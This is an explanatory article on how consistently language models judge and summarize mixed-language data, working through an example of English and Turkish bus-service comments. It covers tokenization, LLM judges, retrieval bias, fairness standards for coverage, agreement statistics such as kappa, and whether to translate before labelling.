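# Consistency of language models' judgments across languages when summarizing mixed-language data

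## What happens when a model summarizes data in several languages

Mixed-language data is a collection of texts in two or more languages, or a single text that switches between them. People give such data to language models and ask for one summary, or for one set of labels such as topics and scores. A model is consistent across languages if it judges the same content the same way in every language. A consistent model can still be wrong, since it can make the same mistake in every language.

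Suppose a city collects 1,000 comments on its bus service, 900 in English and 100 in Turkish, and asks a model for the ten main points. Nobody in the office reads Turkish. The model returns ten fluent English sentences, and nothing in them shows whether it gave a complaint in Turkish as much weight as the same complaint in English.

### What the model receives

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. It handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters according to the company's *Glossary*, and the number varies by language.

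The variation comes from how developers build the list of possible tokens. Sequences frequent in the training text become single tokens, while rarer ones stay in short pieces. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of how current models split African languages, cites earlier measurements in which the same meaning took up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. *TabiBERT* (2025), a paper on a Turkish language model, reports a milder case, in which one multilingual model's tokenizer (the component that splits the text) produced 41% more tokens on Turkish text than a tokenizer built for Turkish.

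Token counts matter because they determine cost and because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can refer to while it writes. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) found that almost every model it measured uses about 1.4 tokens per English word. At 50 words each, the bus comments would total roughly 80,000 tokens, even if Turkish needed three tokens per word. They would fit in a 128,000-token window. A hundred thousand comments would not, and the city would need retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds the comments that look relevant and only those go into the context window.

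A language's resource level is the amount of text available in it for training models. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, estimate it from each language's share of a large public web crawl. They class Turkish as high-resource, though it makes up only about 1.3% of the bytes in a multilingual training collection that *TabiBERT* describes. So the bus comments are a fairly easy case, and a hundred comments in Yoruba would be harder.

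### Three languages in one request

The item language is the language of the text the model judges. A comment that reads *Otobüs yine gelmedi* ("the bus didn't come again") is a Turkish item. The prompt language is the language of the instruction, which is English if the city types "List the ten main points." The output language is the language of the answer, which would be Turkish if the city wanted the same list for a Turkish residents' association.

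The languages of the data, the instructions and the output can each change the result independently, so it helps to consider them separately. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) covers 27 languages and keeps the judged text the same. When the researchers wrote the instructions in the language of that text, scores rose with some models and fell with others, so averaging over models hid the effect. Claude infers the output language from the conversation unless told otherwise, and Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page advises developers to state it. That seems a sensible precaution when the comments are in Turkish and the instruction is in English.

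### One call or a pipeline

The city could paste all 1,000 comments into a single request. The model then selects, weighs and writes in one step, leaving no intermediate record to inspect. Alternatively, the city could build a pipeline in which the model labels each comment, ordinary code counts the labels, and the model writes up the ten most frequent topics. A Turkish comment then counts the same as an English one, but the totals can still be skewed if the model labels similar comments differently depending on their language.

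Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 interviews with Claude users in 70 languages. Classifiers built on Claude assigned each interview one main wish, any number of concerns, and a sentiment score from 1 to 7. Researchers then calculated the share of people who scored 5 or above (67% worldwide) and compared countries. If the classifiers scored the same remark higher in one language than in another, part of that error would appear in the results as a difference between countries.

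### Where language can change the ten points

Comments may be translated before a model summarizes them. Turkish verbs can mark hearsay. For example, *gelmedi* means that the bus did not come, while *gelmemiş* means that it apparently did not, from what the speaker has heard or inferred. A translation that drops "apparently" makes hearsay read like a firsthand account. Leaving the comments in Turkish avoids this error, but the summary then depends entirely on how well the model handles Turkish.

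The next step is labelling, in which a language model assigns each comment a topic and perhaps a severity score. A model in this role is called an LLM judge. Zhou and colleagues gave four such judges the same material in 23 languages, professionally translated, and asked for scores from 1 to 5. Turkish versions averaged 3.41 and English ones 3.25, and the averages for all languages ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi. The judges were open models from 2024 and 2025, and the material was chatbot answers rather than public comments. Still, two somewhat newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also scored English among the most strictly and Hindi among the most leniently. The same study tested reward models, which score answers numerically and which developers mostly use to train other models. These gave English the lowest average of all 23 languages.

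A difference of 0.16 points is harmless for many purposes. But it matters when the city applies a cut-off, such as passing on every comment with a severity of 4 or more, because a small shift in the average can move many comments across the cut-off.

Errors in topic labels can have larger consequences. Suppose 60 comments, 30 in English and 30 in Turkish, complain about a cancelled evening route. That makes it the tenth most common complaint, just ahead of dirty seats, which 55 people mention, all in English. If the model misses six of the Turkish complaints about the route, it still labels 994 of the 1,000 comments correctly, but the route's total falls to 54 and it drops out of the summary.

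When a collection is too large for the context window, the summary also depends on which documents are selected. Many retrieval systems use a reranker, a model that sorts the search results by relevance before the language model sees them. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers favoured documents in English and in the language of the query. With one widely used reranker, those languages made up around 60% of the candidate documents. If an official searched the bus comments in English, both tendencies would put the Turkish comments at a disadvantage.

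Then the model has to weigh what it has, which is hardest when items contradict each other. One English comment might give the last evening bus as eleven o'clock and a Turkish one as nine. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, planted contradictions of this kind in collections of news articles, swapped the languages of the conflicting sentences, and put the question to 12 models. The models nearly always gave one answer and left out the other. GPT-5.2 did so in all 2,400 trials with collections of about 1,000 words. (The prompt asked for a name only, but most contradictions still went unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction.)

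Overall, the 12 models favored English over Turkish in the short collections but showed no clear preference at 25,000 words. Factors other than language, such as the form of the name, determined the outcome in at least 90% of cases.

Details can also be lost when the model writes the summary, because ten points leave little room. A complaint made by 30% of the Turkish commenters may come from only 3% of the English ones, and a model could reasonably merge it into a vaguer point about "service levels" that no longer mentions the evening route.

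In the last step, the city will probably use another language model to check each point against the comments. That model is also an LLM judge and may have the same weaknesses. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* cites work by Fu and Liu, who had models score identical content in 25 languages and found agreement across languages of only about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check also covers only whether each point is accurate, so if all ten points come from English comments, they can all pass even though points from comments in other languages are missing.

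### Kinds of mixed-language data

The bus comments resemble open-ended survey answers, which are often short and give little context. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo sort such answers in German into categories. Short answers make the labelling step error-prone, because the model has few words to go on and little context to make up for any weakness in the language.

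Conflicts between sources arise more often in news, because outlets in different countries cover the same event in their own languages and their accounts may disagree. *A Mixed-Language Multi-Document News Summarization Dataset* (Gao, Nan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 10,992 clusters of such articles in four languages, each cluster with a reference summary.

Chat logs are longer and messier, and companies hold more of them than any team could read. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) records the language and topic of each conversation before grouping similar conversations.

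Some texts also switch language mid-sentence, as in *Şoför çok kaba* ("the driver is very rude"), *I waited forty minutes*. Any procedure that first sorts items by language fails on these texts. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content in an English frame, a standard language detector classified 44% of the texts as English. A city that set separate severity cut-offs for English and Turkish would apply the wrong one to some messages from bilingual residents.

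### Why exam scores do not settle the matter

As models have improved, the gap between languages has nearly closed on exam questions. Anthropic publishes results on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 42 languages. Each figure below is a percentage of the same model's score in English.

| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |
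| Swahili | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Bengali | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Arabic | 96.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Korean | 97.0 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Indonesian | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| German | 97.4 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Japanese | 97.4 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Italian | 97.7 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| French | 97.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
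| Portuguese (Brazil) | 98.1 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Spanish | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |

The table does not include Turkish. Each score leaves out up to 1.7% of the questions, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Model size matters more, as Fable 5.2 loses 1.5% of its English score in Yoruba and Haiku 5.5 loses 13%. The models ran at their maximum effort setting, but a team with many comments to label may well choose the cheaper model at a lower setting.

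The size of the gap also depends on the task. Hakimov and colleagues argue that scores on translated exams reflect the quality of the translation as well as a model's ability in the language, so they had models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages instead. GPT-5.4 scored 91.0 in Turkish and 91.8 in English, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.0 and 84.4. They ran each language only once, so GPT-5.4's 0.8-point gap is meaningless, but Claude's 9.4-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

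A model with perfect exam results in every language could still judge items inconsistently when summarizing them. Exams mark answers right or wrong, but judging places items on a scale, which a model can apply differently from one language to another. Some of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, yet with the same cut-off score for every language, the share of answers they accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Exams also present one question at a time, in one language, whereas a model writing a summary has to choose among items in different languages to fit a few lines.

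In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked the same question in each language. The facts were too recent for the models to have learned them in training. When only the non-English article contained the answer, the commercial models, including GPT-5.5, found it about equally often in either language. When the articles contradicted each other, all eight models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English.

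The researchers then swapped the contents, putting the original fact in the English article and the altered one in the other-language article. GPT-5.5 now gave the original fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language. This effect is much larger than the one Östling and Kurfalı found, perhaps because whole articles in one language give a model more text to match against the question than a single planted sentence does.

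## Deciding what should not depend on language, and how to measure it

The city has to decide what should stay the same across languages before it can treat a difference as an error. Several standards are plausible, and a summary can meet one while failing another.

### Three standards that can conflict

The simplest standard is consistency, which means the same content gets the same judgment in every language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) applies this standard to LLM judges. But the standard covers only one item at a time, so it can't be used to decide how many of the ten points should come from the Turkish comments.

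Proportional coverage sets a numerical target by matching a language's share of the summary to its share of the data, so 100 Turkish comments out of 1,000 would get one point in a ten-point summary. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021), a study of how readers perceive fairness in summaries, compares this with equal representation, which would give each of the two languages five points. The argument for equal representation is that people should not lose out because of undeserved inequalities. In the city's case, though, giving five points to a tenth of the comments could push out concerns that many more residents share.

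Neither rule accounts for repetition. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of reviews in which the positive two-thirds mostly repeat two topics, while the negative third covers four. A proportional summary has to mention a positive topic twice to fill the quota. The alternative is to count distinct concerns. Suppose the English comments raise eight concerns and the Turkish comments raise four, two of which are the same. There are then ten distinct concerns, one for each point in the summary. The Turkish comments support four of those points, two of which the English comments also support. So the Turkish comments should support one, four or five points, depending on the rule.

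Counting distinct concerns also has a drawback, because a complaint from one person takes up as much space as a complaint from 200. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applies a compromise from voting theory to public consultations. If a summary of *n* people's views has *k* points, every group of at least *n*/*k* people with a common concern must include someone who agrees with at least one of those points. With 1,000 people and ten points, the threshold is 100. The 60 residents who complained about the evening route would be too few for this guarantee, whatever language they wrote in. Hafid and colleagues compared several selection methods on real consultation data, and none did best on every criterion.

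The third standard is equal error rates, meaning that the model misses severe complaints equally often in each language and raises false alarms equally often. A model can give a comment and its translation the same score and still fail this standard. If it classifies sarcasm as praise in both languages, and 2% of English complaints but 10% of Turkish ones are sarcastic, it will miss a larger share of the Turkish complaints. The city could compensate with a lower severity cut-off for Turkish, but then two comments with the same content and the same score could get different labels.

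A model's labels can be less reliable in one language than in another even when its error rates are the same in both. Suppose 90 of the 900 English comments and 50 of the 100 Turkish ones are severe, and the model mislabels 10% of severe comments and 10% of non-severe comments in each language. It then flags 162 English comments as severe, of which 81 are, and 50 Turkish comments, of which 45 are.

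One summary can rarely meet all three standards, but each suits a different step of a pipeline. The "same content, same judgment" standard makes sense for labelling, because the totals depend on it. Choosing the ten points requires a coverage rule, and setting that rule is a decision about how to treat residents, not a technical matter. Equal error rates matter most when someone acts on individual comments, for example by sending an inspector.

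A prompt that asks only for "the ten main points" leaves the model to decide how to choose them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. These were minorities of opinion, not language, but the Turkish commenters could face the same problem.

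### When a difference is legitimate

What counts as the same content is not always obvious. The Turkish sentence *Otobüs bir zahmet vaktinde gelse* translates word for word as a polite wish, "if the bus would take the trouble to come on time," but many Turkish readers would hear exasperation. A model that scores the Turkish as more severe than the mild English version is therefore more accurate than one that scores them the same.

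Words without an equivalent cause similar trouble. A *dolmuş* is a shared minibus that follows a set route and picks up passengers along the way. If a translator writes "minibus," a request for a dolmuş may end up under a different topic.

Writers also differ in what they know. In the earlier example, an English comment put the last evening bus at eleven o'clock and a Turkish one put it at nine. If the person who wrote in Turkish lives on that route, that is a good reason to favor nine, and it would be just as good a reason if the comment were in English.

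One useful test is whether someone can justify the difference in judgment without mentioning the language. The city can check this by replacing the Turkish comment with a faithful English translation and a note on its tone and the writer's location. If the judgment stays the same, the difference probably came from the content, but if it changes, the language may be responsible.

The argument for strict sameness is that people should be able to treat versions in different languages as interchangeable. Pernes, Correia and Mendes (2024), in *Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, require summaries of a document in several languages to convey identical information, and point to legal and regulatory uses. Residents who read the city's report in English before a public meeting should arrive with the same facts as those who read it in Turkish. Few residents will read both versions, so few would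 notice a discrepancy.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes a model that has been told its user is British, yet answers a question about literature with Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. The user is British in both cases, so the switch is a failure to follow instructions.

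The best argument against requiring the same answer in every language is that the answer required is often the English one. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) found that most multilingual medical tests translate the questions from one language and keep the original answers. But medical guidelines differ between countries. For osteoporosis, American guidelines use a fracture-risk tool with about ten variables, while those of German-speaking countries use one with more than fifty. The paper also cites a study of a health chatbot for Indian women, in which a benchmark penalized dietary advice suited to India because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

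The argument against requiring the same answer in every language is that language carries information about the speaker's culture, and a good answer adapts to that culture. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to the same prompts in six languages and found systematic differences that matched known differences in how speakers of those languages communicate.

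Bui and colleagues, however, note that language is a poor guide to culture, since a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which tested models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, shows how adapting to the language can backfire. When asked about 14 Arabic-speaking countries, the models gave the same answer for all of them on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic. If the country matters, naming it in the prompt is safer.

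Professionals disagree about whether a medical answer should be the same in every language. When Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States, about 54% of medical professionals, 61% of language-technology researchers and 19% of anthropologists said it should. Respondents had to choose between two positions, although the right answer may depend on the question. For example, screening guidelines vary between countries, but how a drug works does not.

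Summarizing comments is more like explaining how a drug works than giving advice, because the task is to report existing comments. A sensible default is therefore to keep labels and facts the same across languages, though the report's tone and explanations can adapt to its readers.

### Measuring changes in labels and scores

The cleanest measurements use parallel data, which has the same content in two or more languages, so that language is the only intended difference. The city could have a professional translate 100 English comments into Turkish and then have the model label both versions. This is a swap test, which changes only the language of an item and checks whether the output changes. The simplest result is the flip rate:

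flip rate = items whose label changes ÷ items tested

If eight of 100 labels change when the comments are in Turkish, the flip rate is 8%, whatever the direction of the changes. But the number of comments labeled "severe" rises by eight if all eight change to "severe", and stays the same if four change each way.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) measured how often models' answers changed between languages and in which direction. Eight models voted on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, and a Mistral model did so on 50%. The study also used McNemar's test to compare the number of changes in each direction. Only the Mistral and Llama models leaned significantly towards yes or no in some languages. A Qwen model was inconsistent on about 17% of the questions but showed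 no significant lean.

The way refusals are counted affects how consistent a model appears. The Mistral model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused. If refusals count as no, that figure falls to about 48%. Resck and colleagues warn that dropping invalid answers makes a model look more consistent than it is, so they treat each invalid answer as a separate category that matches no other answer.

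For numerical scores, the basic measure is the score shift:

score shift = average of (Turkish score − English score) over the same items

The average shift in scores between languages can hide changes in opposite directions. If a model scores 50 mild complaints one point higher in one language than in another, and 50 severe ones one point lower, the average shift is zero even though every complaint has a wrong score in at least one language. Zhou and colleagues found that correcting each language by its average shift removed only 60.9% of the differences in acceptance rates, partly because the effect of language varied from item to item.

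The acceptance gap shows what a shift does to decisions:

acceptance gap = share of items that pass the cut-off in one language − share that pass in another

With more than two languages, researchers usually subtract the lowest share from the highest, so the gap tends to grow as they add languages. The gap also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is so low that everything passes, the gap is zero however biased the scores are.

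Developers often validate judges with a different measure:

pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the better item scores higher ÷ pairs tested

Pairwise accuracy cannot detect a uniform score shift when both items in a pair are in the same language, because adding half a point to every Turkish score, for example, leaves their order unchanged. Zhou and colleagues compare this to restaurant ratings. A 3.5 on the Japanese site Tabelog can mean a restaurant is excellent, while a 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States can mean it is ordinary, yet both sites could still rank the same two restaurants in the same order.

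That is why the reward models in their study could rank answers well and still accept very different shares of them across languages. On a loaded question about free speech, for example, Skywork-LLaMA-8B scored the better answer higher in both English and Ukrainian. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, which was below the cut-off for acceptance, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which was above it.

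### Measuring coverage

Labels can be perfectly consistent while the summary still neglects a language. Coverage is the share of a summary's points that rest on items in a given language, and the coverage ratio compares it with that language's share of the data:

coverage ratio = share of points that rest on Turkish items ÷ share of items in Turkish

A ratio of 1 means proportional coverage. In the example with ten distinct concerns, Turkish comments support four points, so their ratio is 4. The English ratio is 0.89, since English comments support eight points and make up 90% of the data. Two points count for both languages, so anyone reporting the ratio has to say how they treat shared points. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, so a point that misreports the Turkish comments raises the Turkish ratio as much as a correct one.

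Li and colleagues start from the items instead. Their Equal Coverage measure estimates how likely an average item in each group is to support a given point in the summary, then compares each group with the overall average:

Equal Coverage = average over groups of |*p* − *p*ₖ|

Here *p*ₖ is the average for group *k* and *p* is the average for all items. If a typical English comment supports 10% of the points, a typical Turkish one supports 6%, and the overall average is 9.6%, the measure is 2 percentage points. A value of 0 would mean perfect equality. Repetition causes no problem, because one point can cover many similar comments.

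Li and colleagues also average the differences over many summaries, because one result can't show whether the same group is covered less every time. They developed the measures for groups defined by sentiment or political position, and used a model trained on English to decide whether a document supports a point. If the model used for this step is weaker in Turkish, it could make the coverage of Turkish comments look worse than it is.

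### Agreement beyond chance

A model that labels every comment "not severe" has a flip rate of zero. Kappa is meant to correct for this kind of empty agreement:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, such as those a model gives to the English and Turkish versions of the same items.

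Suppose a judge labels 100 claims "correct" or "incorrect" in both languages, and the labels agree on 92 claims. In one scenario, the judge labels 95 claims "correct" in each language, and in the other it labels 50 "correct" in each.

| | "Correct" 95 times | "Correct" 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" in both languages | 91 | 46 |
| "Incorrect" in both languages | 1 | 46 |
| "Correct" in English only | 4 | 4 |
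| "Correct" in Turkish only | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

In the first scenario, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so agreement can be at most 0.095 above chance, and the judge's is 0.015 above. In the second, the judge's agreement is 0.42 above chance, out of a possible 0.50.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found a real example when three people classified 57 clinical trials. Their agreement on one feature was 84.2%, but kappa was only 0.042. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.91 in the first scenario above and 0.84 in the second.

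The low kappa is still informative. In the first scenario, the judge labelled nine claims "incorrect" in at least one language, but only one of them in both. This inconsistency is serious if the purpose is to catch false claims, and an AC1 of 0.91 hides it. Kappa is better reported with the raw agreement and the counts for the rarer label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement for much the same reason.

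Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two languages by treating each language as a separate rater. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) sets out the calculation, which starts with the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. If a comment is labelled "severe" in four languages and "not severe" in a fifth, six of the ten pairs agree, so the item scores 0.6. *P*ₒ is the average score over all items, and *P*ₑ is the sum of the squared shares of each label.

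The paradox also applies to Fu and Liu's results, including their average kappa of about 0.3, because every answer they gave the judges was correct. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of just 0.14, which works out to about 96% agreement between pairs of languages.

Fleiss' kappa also counts ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5, and its average can hide one language that differs from all the others. Agreement between pairs of languages can be much higher than agreement across the whole set. If five languages each deviate on a different 5% of items, any two agree on 90%, but all five agree on only 75%. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge in Asian languages, found that consistency dropped sharply as the number of languages increased.

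### Errors that consistency cannot reveal

If a model reads every sarcastic complaint as praise in both English and Turkish, its flip rate on those complaints is zero, even though every label is wrong. Equal accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. Resck and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 60% of questions correctly in each of two languages but misses no question in both. With yes-or-no labels, its answers in the two languages would agree on only 20% of questions.

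Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* by dividing the number of facts a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. The 60% model would score 0.2. However, the calculation ignores facts the model gets wrong in both languages, so a model that gets the same ten facts right in both languages and the other 90 wrong in both scores a perfect 1.

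A judge needs to be checked against human labels separately in each language. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's accuracy on each type of item, such as correct and incorrect claims, and averaging the results. If 95 of 100 claims are correct, a judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### Separating language effects from noise

A model may also label the same text differently from one run to the next. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which model judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, the least random setting, but as few as 70% at temperature 1. So a label that changes between English and Turkish might also have changed between two English runs.

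The city should therefore label each version at least twice. With two possible labels and independent runs, the effect of language is:

flip rate between languages − average flip rate within each language = average of (*p* − *q*)²

For each item, *p* is the probability that the model labels it "severe" in English, and *q* is the same probability in Turkish. If language makes no difference, *p* equals *q*, and the rate of label changes between languages minus the average rate between runs in the same language should be zero. Suppose 8% of labels change between languages, 6% between two English runs and 8% between two Turkish runs. The same-language average is 7%, so the difference is 1 percentage point.

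Even a remainder this small could mean that the probability of "severe" is 20 percentage points higher in Turkish for a quarter of the comments, since a quarter of 0.2² is 0.01. On average, five more comments in every hundred would then count as severe in Turkish. The city should therefore also compare how often each label appears in the two languages.

Running a judge repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but does not remove bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and ran each item three to five times to test repeatability. Two of the most repeatable judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. A judge that favours one language could be just as repeatable.

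## Translating everything first or reading the originals

The city can process its 900 English and 100 Turkish comments in three ways. It can translate the Turkish comments into English before labeling all the comments. It can leave them in Turkish and give the model an English instruction. Or it can use a Turkish instruction for the Turkish comments and an English one for the rest.

### What each procedure gains and costs

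If the city translates first, the judge reads only English, which removes one source of inconsistency. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) found that judges changed 10.7–14.4% of their verdicts when the same pairs of answers appeared in Chinese, or in a mix of Chinese and English, instead of English. Translating first also lets staff read every comment, but the judge can't recover anything the translator dropped.

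Translation adds a step, though it can save tokens later. At three tokens per word, a 50-word Turkish comment takes 150 tokens, against about 70 in English. Translating it means reading 150 tokens and writing 70, so the city comes out ahead if it processes each comment at least three times. (Providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes, which pushes the break-even point back a little.)

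If the comments are left untranslated and the instruction is in English, the model judges every comment against the same definition of "severe". *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses this setup for its LLM judge so that the quality of a translated prompt can't influence the scores. This option also takes the least work to set up. However, any weakness the model has in Turkish remains, and staff who don't read Turkish can't check the labels.

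Reading the originals does not always avoid translation, because models often switch to English when they reason about text in other languages. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that when models reasoned in English, translation mistakes caused a substantial share of their wrong answers.

Writing the instruction in Turkish keeps each request in one language, but the city no longer uses the same instruction for every language. "Severe" could become *ciddi* ("serious") or *ağır* ("heavy" or "grave"), and the choice may change the scores. With ten languages, someone has to write and test ten instructions.

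The evidence mostly favors English instructions. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) had judges, mostly fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, score Spanish and Basque answers using a guide written either in English or in the language of the answer. The judges did consistently better with the English guide. When given that guide, judges that had trained with English guides reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges that had trained on fully translated material. The training translations were machine-generated, so poor wording may explain part of the gap. The effect varied by model in the 27-language study mentioned earlier, so the city should test its own.

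### Direct comparisons

In the test closest to the bus comments, Milano, Plum and colleagues (*Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, 2026) split 300 Luxembourgish reader comments from the website of Luxembourg's national broadcaster into 1,524 sentences. Experts labeled each sentence by the attitude to language it expresses, such as a fear that Luxembourgish is dying out. Four models then labeled the originals and their translations, always with an English prompt.

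Two other studies used smaller models. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) compared languages on BELEBELE, a reading test with the same passages and questions in 122 language variants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) had models check claims against news evidence, before and after GPT-4o-mini translated the claims into English.

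| Task | Model | Original | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling Luxembourgish comments | GPT-5 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| Labeling Luxembourgish comments | DeepSeek-V3 | 53.7 | 49.0 |
| Labeling Luxembourgish comments | Qwen3-Next-80B | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Labeling Luxembourgish comments | Magistral Small | 43.6 | 46.2 |
| Reading questions, Urdu and Yoruba | Qwen3-4B | 46.0 | 85.4 |
| Reading questions, Urdu and Yoruba | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 44.3 |
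| Checking Greek claims | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 64.2 |
| Checking Greek claims | Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| Checking Romanian claims | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 50.5 |
| Checking Romanian claims | Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.2 | 42.6 |

The Luxembourgish figures are weighted F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false labels. The others are percentages correct.

The effect of translation depends as much on the model as on the language. On the same comments, translation raised GPT-5's score by almost 4 points and lowered DeepSeek-V3's by almost 5. Better translations didn't widen GPT-5's lead in English, which was 3.2 points on sentences with lightly checked machine translations and only 0.3 on a separate set whose translations the researchers had corrected by hand. Milano and colleagues conclude that keeping the original text is more appropriate. Luxembourgish is closely related to German, though,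 so models may handle it better than expected from its small amount of training text.

The fact-checking gains are harder to interpret. Shah counted only "refuted" as a correct answer, so the scores mostly measure how readily a model rejects a claim. Llama rejected far more Romanian claims once they were translated into English, but a greater tendency to reject any claim, true or false, would produce the same result.

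Mitra and Agrawal also gave the models the original and the English side by side. On the Urdu and Yoruba reading questions, Qwen3-4B scored 81.7% with both versions, lower than with English alone. On a harder exam, the score was highest with both versions, at 44.6%, compared with 35.9% for English alone and 28.6% for the original alone. The reading questions come from BELEBELE, which has its own English version of each question, so the English in that test is probably cleaner than a machine translation of a hastily written comment.

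For some languages the case for translating is much clearer. *BYOL* (2026) found that models' accuracy dropped by more than 50% on exam questions in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. Translating the questions first raised accuracy by 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for GPT-5. The researchers translated with their own system, which outperformed Microsoft's Azure Translator. General language models translated Inuktitut far worse than dedicated systems did.

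*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested.

None of the models in these comparisons is newer than 2025. Translation has less room to improve the results of a model such as Fable 5.2, which scores nearly as well on exams in Yoruba as in English.

### How translation changes a comment

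Translation tends to make tone less extreme. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each language to rate politeness from 0 to 1, using ratings by native speakers. They then compared ordinary text in each language with text machine-translated into it from English. The translations had almost no very rude or very polite sentences, and their politeness scores varied less. The standard deviation was 0.20 for native Japanese and 0.09 for translated Japanese. For Spanish, it was 0.23 for native text and 0.17 for translated text.

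The study also correlated the style of each text with the style of its translation. Google Translate had the highest average correlation, at only 0.58, and GPT-4 was close behind. Translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese lost the most style, so a city translating into English may fare better. Asking for the style to be preserved raised the average for politeness from 0.53 to 0.60. Standard translation-quality scores did not reflect these losses, so a supplier's high score does not guarantee that angry comments still sound angry.

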